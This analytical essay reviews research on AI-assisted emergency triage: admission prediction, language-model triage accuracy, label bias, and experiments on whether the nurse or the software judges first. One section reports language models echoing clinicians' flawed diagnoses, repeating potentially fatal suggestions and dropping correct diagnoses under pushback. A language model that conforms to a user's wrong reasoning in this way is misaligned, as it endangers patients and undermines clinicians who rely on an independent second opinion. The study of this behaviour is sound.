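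HealthDay's *AI might be able to ease ER overcrowding and boarding* reports that the researchers gave the model the triage results, so its predictions already drew on some of what the nurses knew. For example, if a nurse recorded that a patient was breathless, that observation contributed to the model's prediction before anyone added their own prediction.

Triage nurses at a community hospital did better, predicting admission with 85.8% accuracy, about the same as the Mount Sinai model (Armstrong, 2025, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions*). This doesn't show that those nurses would match the model on the same patients, because accuracy depends heavily on the share of patients a hospital admits.

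### Predicting admission is a different task from triage

Predicting admission is a different task from the triage nurse's, which is to decide who can safely wait. A young man with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes but may go home the same day. A patient who has become too weak to live alone may need a hospital bed but can often wait an hour for a doctor. Ranking these two patients by their predicted chance of admission would put them in the wrong order, even if the predictions were accurate.

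*Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* describes the Emergency Severity Index as designed mainly to prioritise care rather than to predict where the patient goes next. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* also states that triage of children is not intended to predict outcomes. The Mount Sinai researchers, by contrast, aimed to predict admissions. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* says advance notice could reduce boarding, in which admitted patients stay in the emergency department because no inpatient bed is free.

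The model might well predict Mrs Alder's admission, since she is 76, diabetic and unwell. The bed manager would find that useful, but the triage nurse could not learn from it that Mrs Alder needs an ECG in the next ten minutes. He could agree that she will probably stay overnight and still leave her at level 3.

### Language models on records from Lille and Hong Kong

Newer studies use language models, which can read a nurse's free-text notes as well as the vital signs. In a study from Vilnius, ChatGPT 3.5 triaged less accurately than nurses and doctors, but OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and results for old models are weak evidence about current ones.

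The Lille study appears to show a large advantage for software. Lansiaux tested a French language model, FlauBERT, combined with a conventional prediction program. The combination matched the physicians' consensus exactly for 90.0% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the nurses. It under-triaged 4.6% of patients and over-triaged 5.4%.

Neither the software's score nor the nurses' is reliable. Lansiaux used 526 of the 657 patients to train the software and the other 131 to test it. The software was 100% accurate on the training patients but only about 50% accurate on the test patients, which means it had largely memorised its examples. A program that gets all 526 training patients and half of the test patients right scores 90% overall, so the headline figure may well include patients whose answers the software had already seen. The study's 87.8% sensitivity for the two most urgent levels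 covers all 90 such patients in the sample, including those used in training.

The paper gives contradictory figures for how often the nurses' ratings were more than one level away from the consensus. One part gives 47 patients, which would be 7%, and another gives about half. The sample was also unusual, because fewer than ten nurses, all volunteers, recorded their interviews, and the 657 patients were under 1% of the 73,236 who visited during those seven months. Lansiaux acknowledges the overfitting and selection bias and does not consider the software ready for use.

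The Hong Kong study is smaller but much more informative. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, on 236 visits to one public hospital in 2023. Before rating each patient, the system retrieved relevant passages from the local triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 past visits, and added both to the model's prompt. Two senior triage nurses, who did not know the original rating, rated each case from the same written information, and a third settled their disagreements.

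The system chose the same triage level as these experts, out of five, for about 80% of patients. Without the guidelines and past cases, the same model matched them for 54%. When Wong grouped the levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, the full system rated 30 of the 236 patients too high and 3 too low, while the model alone rated 68 too high and 4 too low. Adding the guidelines and past cases therefore cut over-triage by more than half and made almost no difference to under-triage, which was already rare.

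Wong also compared the ratings with what happened to 226 of the patients. The study counted 130 of them as having a serious course, which ranged from death or emergency surgery to an ordinary admission or intravenous treatment. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is important at this hospital because urgent patients typically wait about 32 minutes and non-urgent ones about four hours. The original triage nurses rated 117 of the 130 as level 3 or more urgent, and the system rated 124 that way.

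The published totals are detailed enough to work out who caught whom. Wong used McNemar's test, which considers only the patients about whom two raters disagree. Its statistic is:

(difference in catches − 1)² / number of disagreements

The difference is 7 and the reported statistic is 5.14, so there were 36 / 5.14 = 7 disagreements. The system was right in all of them. Wong separately counted which rater made the more harmful error for each patient, and that count gives the same breakdown for the low-risk patients.

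| Who rated the patient level 1, 2 or 3 | Patients with a serious course (130) | Low-risk patients (96) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and system | 117 | 11 |
| System only | 7 | 8 |
| Nurse only | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 6 | 70 |

Group N is empty here because the nurse had also missed every seriously ill patient whom the system missed. They shared six misses, whereas independent errors would probably have produced one or none. Letting either of them escalate would catch the same 124 patients as the system alone but raise false alarms from 19 to 26.

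The nurses and the system both put all 13 patients with a life-threatening course at level 1 or 2. The seven extra patients the system caught were in the middle group, which consisted of patients who needed admission or substantial treatment, so its advantage may partly be skill at predicting admissions. Seven patients at one hospital are also weak evidence for policy. The system took about a minute per patient, and if the nurse has to wait for it, that minute alone would overload the single triage desk in the earlier example.

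### Software that reads the nurse's notes

The empty group in Hong Kong may have more to do with the system's inputs than with its skill. The system read only the complaint, condition on arrival, vital signs and medical history that the triage nurse had entered. A nurse who recognises that a patient is in danger tends to write down the reason, so software that reads the note can reach the same conclusion, and the case then counts as caught by both. When the nurse misses the danger, the note often lacks the clue, and the software is likely to miss it too.

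If Mrs Alder's jaw aches but her nurse never asks about it, the note does not mention it and no program can use it. The nurse also chooses which complaint to enter first and whether to measure her pulse a second time. A program that works from these choices gives a second reading of the same assessment, so it is less independent than a colleague who talks to her. The program can still help, because it may combine her age, tablets and nausea in a way the nurse did not.

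Written records also leave out much of what the nurse sees and hears, and reduce some of it to "looks unwell". A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating or stops to rest between the door and the chair, and can hear whether she can finish a sentence. The Lille researchers recorded the whole conversation between nurse and patient, but the software and the physicians both worked from a typed transcript, which doesn't convey colour, posture or tone of voice. A nurse who moved a patient up a level because of how the patient looked could therefore count as wrong by the experts' standard.

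Comparisons based on completed triage notes favor the software. They give the nurse no credit for what he saw but did not write down, and they give the software a finished note, which it would not have if it ran before the nurse met the patient. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handle missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than conventional prediction software does, which would help a system that runs early. But accuracy on completed notes is a poor guide to accuracy in pre-screening, where patients describe their symptoms themselves. *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that ChatGPT Health, which the public uses without a nurse, under-triaged more than half of the emergencies in a test with written scenarios.

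### Labels that lower a patient's priority

Notes can also mislead software through what they include. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested this with emergency department records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, two American hospitals. They paired patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source language models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should go first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). With neutral clinical information, all three models picked the higher-risk patient at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added details such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency visits, and asked again.

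*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), a news account of the study, reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results among several models and two hospitals, so the typical effect was presumably smaller, but the frequent-visitor label did harm in every model and at both hospitals.

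The researchers also compared neutral with stigmatising descriptions, and the stigmatising ones did more harm each time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Wording may not explain all of that difference, because one pair, "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", describes two different medical situations. The second patient may well be at greater immediate risk. A model that moves this patient down the queue is making a serious error, but the facts could be causing it as well as the tone.

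Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift in this study. Lee and colleagues examined combinations of sex and race and reached a less reassuring conclusion about demographic bias. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Jarrett's group found large differences even among its three models. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its software is free of either problem. The experiment also used pairs of patients, whereas a triage nurse has a full waiting room to consider.

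Staff also often take patients with these labels less seriously, so the nurse and the software may both be wrong about the same patient. If both have access to a record that says "17 visits in the past 12 months", the label can still influence the nurse even when he rates the patient before seeing the software's rating. If it affects both ratings in the same way, there is no disagreement to make him look again. A hospital could hide such details from the software, or from the nurse until he has entered a provisional rating, but some matter clinically. For example, a patient who injects drugs has a higher risk of an infected heart valve.

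### What accuracy can contribute to the choice of order

In the Hong Kong and Lille studies, researchers ran the software on old records, so no nurse could react to its output. At Mount Sinai, the nurses made their own predictions, and the researchers planned to use the model in live work only afterwards. Such studies can measure how often the nurse and the software miss different patients, but not how often a nurse accepts a correct warning or gives up a correct rating when the software disagrees. The order of judgements affects clinical risk through those last two rates.

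The Hong Kong counts can still be used in the model of missed emergencies. With the reliance rates invented for the earlier example, the nurse accepts 90% of correct warnings with an AI-first display and 60% with a nurse-first cross-check. He would then catch about two more of the 130 seriously ill patients with the display (7 × 0.3 = 2.1). Abandoning his own correct ratings would not cause him to miss any patients, because there were none whom only he had caught. The cross-check would catch more patients than the display only if he alone had caught at least six.

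That calculation assumes that the notes would have been the same under either order, but the Hong Kong nurses wrote theirs without seeing a suggestion from the algorithm. If an early suggestion had anchored them, they might have written less, and both the nurses and the algorithm could have missed some of the 117 cases they both caught, an effect that no study of old records would detect.

A hospital could run its own trial before deciding whether nurses or the software should go first. For a few months, nurses would triage as usual while the software rated the same patients without showing nurses its ratings. Reviewers who had seen neither rating would judge the cases in which the two differed and a sample of those in which they agreed. Mount Sinai got more than 500 nurses to record predictions during ordinary shifts, so such a trial is feasible. If nurses caught almost no patients that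 the software missed, the hospital would have less reason to have them rate patients before seeing the software's rating, at least while they kept writing notes as full as those in the trial.

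## Experiments that change whether the person or the system judges first

To measure how the order of judgements affects decisions, researchers have to give people the same cases and software and vary when the software's answer appears. Several groups have done this with veterinary radiologists, physicians and members of the public. None of the participants in the experiments below were triage nurses or had patients waiting to be seen.

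### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

Most early experiments used members of the public, but Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. AI software gave a probability for every finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the software's output together. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

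When the software flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time, and the group that judged first did so 65% of the time. The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings close to the threshold, where a finding rated at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one rated at 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and by 11 in the group that judged first. Radiologists who judged first hardly ever revised their judgments, so most of their 11 points must come from the images themselves. The triangle's effect on the AI-first group was therefore probably closer to 13 points than 24.

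On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, where the correct answer is most reliable, the AI-first group was more accurate than the other group when the software was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few participants, either gap could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the gaps mean that the AI-first order gives more correct answers if the software is right more than two-thirds of the time. This software was right on 94% of all findings, and the AI-first group was slightly more accurate overall, at 91% against 90%. But missed cases matter most in triage, and the two groups missed almost the same share of real findings (16% and 17%).

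The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the software's output, about 5% of the answers on which they and the software had disagreed. If the nurse in the invented emergency department accepted 5% of the software's correct warnings and gave up 5% of his own correct ratings, the nurse-first cross-check would miss about 99 emergencies instead of 55, almost as many as with no software.

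Anchoring nearly vanished for findings that need immediate care. The AI-first group reported 67% of the critical findings that the software flagged, and the other group reported 65%. For the non-critical findings it flagged, the figures were 76% and 65%. This result may not apply to emergency triage, because the radiologists knew from a finding's name whether it was critical, while a triage nurse has to decide whether the patient is critical.

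The order also affected how often radiologists wanted help. When they saw a critical finding that the software had not flagged, those in the AI-first group would have asked a colleague 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the other group. Those who had already committed to an answer seem to have been less troubled by the disagreement. A hospital with a nurse-first cross-check may therefore need a rule for when to call a second nurse, since it cannot rely on the first nurse to feel doubtful.

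Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to add time. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a half-minute difference, which is enough to more than double the wait at a busy triage desk.

### Ingredients and court cases

The idea of protecting people from bad advice by making them answer first comes from research on cognitive forcing. A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes the user think about the case. It may show the recommendation only on request, only after the user has answered, or only after a 30-second wait.

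*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared designs of this kind with ordinary displays that explained their recommendations. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar in taste. When the software was wrong, participants who had answered first chose better and followed it less often than those who saw its answer at the start. No design eliminated automation bias. People also tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs than other people did.

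That last finding is a concern for triage because a nurse near the end of a night shift may not want to put in much effort. Time is also limited, so a forced 30-second delay would be tolerable only if it ran while the nurse was still examining the patient.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of judgement order using an invented AI system that advised on criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The advice fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group saw the advice and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the advice and confirmed or changed it.

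In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong advice judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This shows how much wrong advice can hurt, but it is weak evidence about order because only one group had seen the advice. The judgement-first group lost most of its advantage once it had seen the advice too. Its share of correct judgements fell to 43%, compared with 34% in the AI-first group at the equivalent step, and that difference could be due to chance.

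Of the 74 people who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the system's wrong verdict, 32 gave the correct answer, and the other 32 settled on "medium". This kind of compromise would be dangerous in triage. If a nurse correctly thinks of level 2 and the software returns level 4, compromising on level 3 would send an urgent patient to the waiting room. A hospital would miss these errors if it counted only the cases in which nurses adopted the software's exact level.

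In the first experiment, 63% of the people who had seen the advice judged both of the cases in which the system was right correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not seen it. In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony, correct advice had no significant benefit, but wrong advice still moved judgements away from the evidence. After everyone had seen the advice, 31% of the judgement-first group and 30% of the AI-first group were right about all three cases in which the system was wrong.

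Other experiments with lay participants had mixed results on how much order matters. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen found the highest accuracy among people who predicted a defendant's behaviour before seeing an algorithm's estimate, while an earlier study by Fogliato found no difference between the orders. Nurses know far more about their task than these participants did about theirs, which should make them harder to mislead. But a tired 76-year-old with nausea is harder to assess than testimony that plainly points to innocence, and people probably rely more on advice when the evidence is unclear.

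### Why a first judgement blocks good advice as well as bad

If the nurse enters a provisional rating first, the software's rating can't anchor him while he questions Mrs Alder. But Fogliato and colleagues compare the second step to an interruption, because the person has to stop, reopen a completed analysis and confirm or change it. They also cite research showing that people stick to decisions they have put effort into, look for evidence that they were right, and regret a decision more if they reversed it, even when the reversal led to a better result. A nurse who has entered level 3 and is about to call the next patient has all of these reasons to keep Mrs Alder at that level.

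The same reluctance would help her if he had entered level 2 and the software returned level 4. Whether it does more good than harm depends on whether he or the software catches more of the emergencies that the other misses.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with confident software about a critical finding. A hospital could adapt this to triage by asking for a reason only when the nurse keeps a less urgent level than the software's. That would make it easier to accept a warning than to reject it, but would also lead to more over-triage and some typing.

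### A randomised trial with 70 physicians

The largest clinical experiment among these is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training. In one-hour online sessions, each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, with the history, examination findings and laboratory results already provided.

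The system was OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with a long prompt instructing it to act as a partner in diagnosis. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case, read the system's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first wrote answers using ordinary sources like PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. The system could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements with a short critique of each diagnosis.

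Physicians who did not know who had written which answer graded them on a 19-point scale. It covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the AI-second group 82%. With conventional resources alone, physicians scored 75%. The system alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. (The 90% in the paper's abstract appears to be the median.)

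The study had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so the rise to 82% compares the same physicians before and after they consulted the system. Some of them might have improved a little just by reading the case again.

The overall difference was 3.0 points in favour of AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The result makes a very large difference unlikely in this setting, but it does not show that the two orders are equally good.

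The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the paper calls clinically actionable decisions. The groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The actionable part resembles triage most because it is about what to do next. But it was a secondary outcome, one of several the researchers tested, and the test treated each case as independent although each physician completed three or four on average. Results from the same physician tend to be similar, so the interval probably understates the true uncertainty. The researchers also assigned whole sessions, not individual physicians, to one order or the other. They describe the trial as exploratory, and the 8.9-point difference is best treated as a reason to run a larger trial.

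After physicians in the AI-second group consulted the AI, their scores on the actionable part rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 lost one point out of four, and the other lost two. Very poor answers also became rarer, which matters for triage because a missed emergency is a very poor answer. The 8% is not a reason to put AI first, because physicians in the AI-first group recorded no answer before seeing the system's, so we can't know how many of them would have answered better without it.

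Nearly everyone in both groups (96% and 97%) agreed that the system's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. The trial did not establish whether the added confidence was justified, and presumably some of the physicians whose scores fell also felt more confident.

The AI-first group took 631 seconds per case on average and the AI-second group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians, all in the AI-second group, had not followed the procedure for every case; some had pasted in the case without their own answers. Everett and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, as is usual, to preserve the benefit of randomisation. When they removed these six afterwards, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the gap of 92 seconds became statistically significant. An analysis that drops people from only one group is weaker evidence, but it may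 give a better estimate of how long the second-opinion procedure takes when people follow it.

The two gaps are about 9% and 15% of the AI-first time. Lengthening a four-minute triage assessment in the same proportion would add 22 to 35 seconds, about the half-minute that backed up the queue in the earlier example. This scaling is speculative, since a nurse would enter a single number, whereas the physicians wrote out three diagnoses with evidence.

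The use of written cases also limits how well the trial's results apply to triage. The physicians had more than ten minutes per patient and received every relevant fact. A triage nurse has to find the facts, and an early AI suggestion might stop the nurse from asking for them. The trial could not detect this effect because it provided the full history, so it may overstate how well the AI-first order would work at a triage desk.

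### When the system anchors on the clinician

The trial's facilitator noticed during the sessions that the system seemed to repeat what physicians had told it, although its prompt required it to complete its own analysis before considering their answers. To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 encounters from each group, matched by case, and counted how often all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the system's supposedly independent list.

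All three of those diagnoses appeared in 48% of encounters (14 of 29) when the system went second and had received them, compared with 3% (1 of 29) when it went first and had not. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% of encounters when the system went second and 24% when it went first. The sample covers only two of the six cases, and a language model classified whether two phrases meant the same thing, but the gap in diagnoses is very unlikely to be chance.

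This complicates the comparison between the two orders, because physicians in the AI-second group received advice that was less independent as well as later. In 10% of their cases, the system also failed to show the table of agreements and disagreements. These problems may explain some of the AI-first group's advantage on actionable decisions. The trial had no group in which the physician judged first and the system analysed the case without seeing the physician's answer, which is how a proper nurse-first cross-check would work.

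Several of the same researchers then studied the copying directly in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model analysed each case without clinician input, with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, and with flawed reasoning from a simulated inexperienced clinician. The flawed reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and suggested steps that could delay treatment or harm the patient. The prompt again told the models not to imitate the clinician.

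With the expert's input, the models listed the correct diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. Some of that gain must be copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list. With the flawed input, they listed it an average of 5.4 points less often than they did alone. This drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician proposed steps that reviewers judged could cause a death, GPT-4o repeated 78% of them in at least one of 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting repeated 11%.

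Lopez and colleagues also reran the physicians' answers from the trial through GPT-4o. At least three of a physician's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4o's list in 79% of runs when it was given the physician's answers, and in 8% when it was not.

These are simulations of difficult diagnoses, and nobody has shown that a system would copy a triage level at similar rates, although a single number from 1 to 5 is easy to copy. Because the models differ, a hospital would also need to test its own system, and test it again when the vendor changes the underlying model.

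### Calculating the cross-check without the nurse's rating

Software that copies the nurse's rating defeats the purpose of a second opinion, because copying is most harmful when the nurse is wrong. Suppose the software in the invented department repeats the nurse's rating half the time and rates the patient independently the other half. The nurse still accepts 60% of correct warnings and gives up 10% of his own correct ratings when the software disagrees.

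| Urgent patients, out of 500 | Software never sees the rating | Software repeats the rating half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 340 | 370 |
| Only the software catches | 85 | 42.5 |
| Only the nurse catches | 60 | 30 |
| Both miss | 15 | 57.5 |
| Missed after the cross-check | 55 | 77.5 |

The nurse alone misses 100, so the copying has removed half the benefit. Staff would be unlikely to notice, because the nurse and the software now agree on 86% of urgent patients instead of 71%, which makes the software look more reliable and leaves fewer disagreements to slow the queue.

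The remedy is for the software to rate Mrs Alder as soon as her complaint and vital signs are in the record, but for the screen to hide the result until the nurse has entered his provisional rating. Neither rating can then influence the other. Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily, in which the clinician obtains the model's analysis before typing in any reasoning. A hospital can follow this advice without showing the nurse the result early, because the advice concerns what the model is given.

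Even with the number hidden, software that reads free text can pick up most of the nurse's opinion from a note such as "Nausea, probably gastroenteritis". The software could use only the complaint in the patient's own words, the measurements and the medication list, but it may then miss useful observations in the same note, such as that the patient looks grey. A hospital could give the nurse separate fields for what he observes and what he suspects, and let the software read only the first.

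The software's rating should also stay fixed after the nurse has seen it. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with models that had chosen the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. GPT-5 in its reasoning settings switched only 6 to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong, it accepted a correct argument in only about 27% of cases. A nurse who could dispute warnings with a model like GPT-4o could get it to withdraw nearly any of them, and the record might then show that the nurse and the model had agreed.

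Some partial fixes can help when a system has to see the clinician's reasoning. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored most of the lost accuracy in three models without reducing the benefit of expert input. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the rate of repeating potentially fatal suggestions from 32% to 5%, but also discarded some useful suggestions. For triage levels, it is simpler not to send the clinician's rating to the system.

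### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

Both orders end with the nurse comparing his answer with the software's. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a third design, which he calls evaluative AI. The person picks a possibility to consider, and the software shows the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a demonstration for skin cancer, in which users can look up the image features that support or contradict each diagnosis.

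One way to measure the evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le and colleagues used in their house-price experiments:

weight of evidence = log [P(finding if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, a nurse asks about a heart attack in a patient who takes diabetes tablets and has no chest pain. If 30% of patients with a heart attack take diabetes tablets and 15% of similar patients without one do, the ratio is 2 and the weight, using natural logarithms, is +0.69. If 20% of heart attack patients have no chest pain, compared with 80% of the others, the ratio is 0.25 and the weight is −1.39. If the two findings are independent within each group of patients, the weights can be added to give −0.69, which halves the odds of a heart attack. The display could help by reminding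 the nurse that diabetes matters. It could also mislead him by showing stronger evidence against a heart attack, because he might stop considering one even though a 5% chance is ample reason for an ECG.

Le and colleagues tested the design on 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. When the model was wrong, 74% of answers in the first group matched its prediction, compared with 53% in the second. When it was right, 18% of answers in the first group differed from its prediction, compared with 24% in the second. The second group's stated probabilities also matched somewhat better with whether their answers were right, which suggests that seeing the evidence for every option may reduce overconfidence.

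The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours the design that makes people rely on it less. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had found the right price, the ordinary recommendation would have produced more correct answers than that design whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time. People could also still be misled by the evidence. For one house, it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and every participant in a follow-up experiment who saw the full evidence chose that price.

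Both groups took about 18 minutes in total, or a minute and a half to weigh six features and three options for each house. At that pace, weighing the evidence alone would take more than a third of a four-minute triage assessment. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better where people make decisions at scale, and an emergency department with thousands of visits a month probably qualifies.

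A hospital might still use the idea for the minority of patients on whom the nurse and the software disagree. If the nurse entered level 3 and the software then returned level 2, the screen could list the evidence for each level, including the beta blocker that may be keeping Mrs Alder's heart rate down. Unlike a number alone, the list would give the nurse something to check with her while she was still in the chair.

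## Experiments in which the system's advice is sometimes wrong

Software that is right about most patients gives researchers few chances to see what people do when it is wrong, so some researchers give participants a series of cases with suggestions that include some deliberate mistakes. They record whether participants accept each suggestion, whether the final answer is right, and sometimes how sure participants are of it.

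The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure how well nurses distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose two nurses each see ten correct and ten wrong suggestions, and each accepts ten, for an acceptance rate of 50%. One accepts all the correct suggestions and none of the wrong ones. The other accepts five of each, which is no better than chance.

Counting correct and wrong suggestions separately distinguishes these two nurses, but it doesn't show what either would have decided alone. The agreement rates in Tajima's simulation have the same limitation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in breast imaging, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the software's wrong suggestion, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake without it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026)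 developed measures of a system's influence that go beyond agreement. Researchers can also ask for an answer before the suggestion appears, but that turns the experiment into a test of the nurse-first order.

### A pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians recruited from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short, fictional cases of common adult complaints. Each case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it was correct, and gained or lost ten points.

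They accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (84%) and 374 of 748 incorrect ones (50%), so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one.

Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, but they still accepted half of them. Both figures are averages, so they don't prove that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway. A hospital that only surveyed its nurses about trust would not find out how often they follow bad advice.

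Each participant worked through one of two series of cases, both of which began with four correct recommendations. In series A, average trust rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over those four cases. At the fifth case, the first with a wrong recommendation, trust dropped to about 3.5 in both series, before participants had learned of the error. By the last case, it was 3.2 in series A and 4.3 in series B. Trust declined over the whole sequence in series A but not in series B, so repeated errors did not consistently reduce it. Each rating also tended to resemble the previous one, perhaps because recent experience carried over or because some people give higher ratings than others.

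The feedback seems to have taught participants little about spotting errors. Of 68 people, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation. Based on the published totals, participants accepted the ten later ones in 346 of 680 cases (51%). The later errors may have been harder to spot, but there is no sign of improvement. Triage nurses usually get less feedback, since they often never hear what happens to patients after they leave the waiting room.

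The cases limit how far the pilot's results apply to triage. GPT-4 drafted them using a 2010 medical textbook as its reference, and a single physician approved them. Nurses do not usually diagnose primary-care patients or prescribe for them, so some participants may have accepted wrong advice because the task was outside their work. Triage nurses are more used to choosing an acuity level. Choudhury and colleagues also did not verify participants' credentials, and they analysed only 68 of the 113 participants.

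No group worked without advice, so some of the 374 errors might have happened anyway. The scoring treated accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice as equally bad, but at a triage desk, accepting false reassurance about Mrs Alder is much worse than rejecting a correct level 4 for a sprained wrist.

### Judging wounds with and without advice

In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs of wounds whether the surrounding skin was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). Participants first judged images on their own, as a baseline, and then judged images with the software's suggestions, which were sometimes wrong.

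Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, and wrong advice lowered accuracy correspondingly. For example, if people were right half the time with wrong advice, a tenfold increase in the odds would mean they were right 91% of the time with correct advice. The overall effect of adding the software was unclear compared with the baseline, because the gains and losses offset each other. A hospital that compared only average accuracy before and after introducing such a system might conclude that it made no difference.

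*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, analysed 210 participants on the same task, 133 of them nurses. Half of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers had told participants that they would see suggestions, but not that some would be wrong. Nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong suggestions and physicians with 38%, counting "not sure" as half an agreement. After adjustment for training, skill and other factors, the physicians' rate was 9 percentage points lower than the nurses'. In the later analysis, however, profession made no significant difference to accuracy, so there is little reason to think that nurses are much easier to mislead.

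The right answer in this task is uncertain. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, by Busch, Kücking and Hübner, reports that clinicians agree only moderately about maceration, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts from two German hospitals had assessed the images beforehand, but a participant who agreed with a "wrong" suggestion may sometimes have had a defensible view.

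### Nursing students looking for emergencies

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the experiment closest to triage. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases for signs of an imminent emergency, using three kinds of display with different combinations of recommendations and explanations. With every display, they did better when the algorithm was most correct and worse when it was most misleading. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%.

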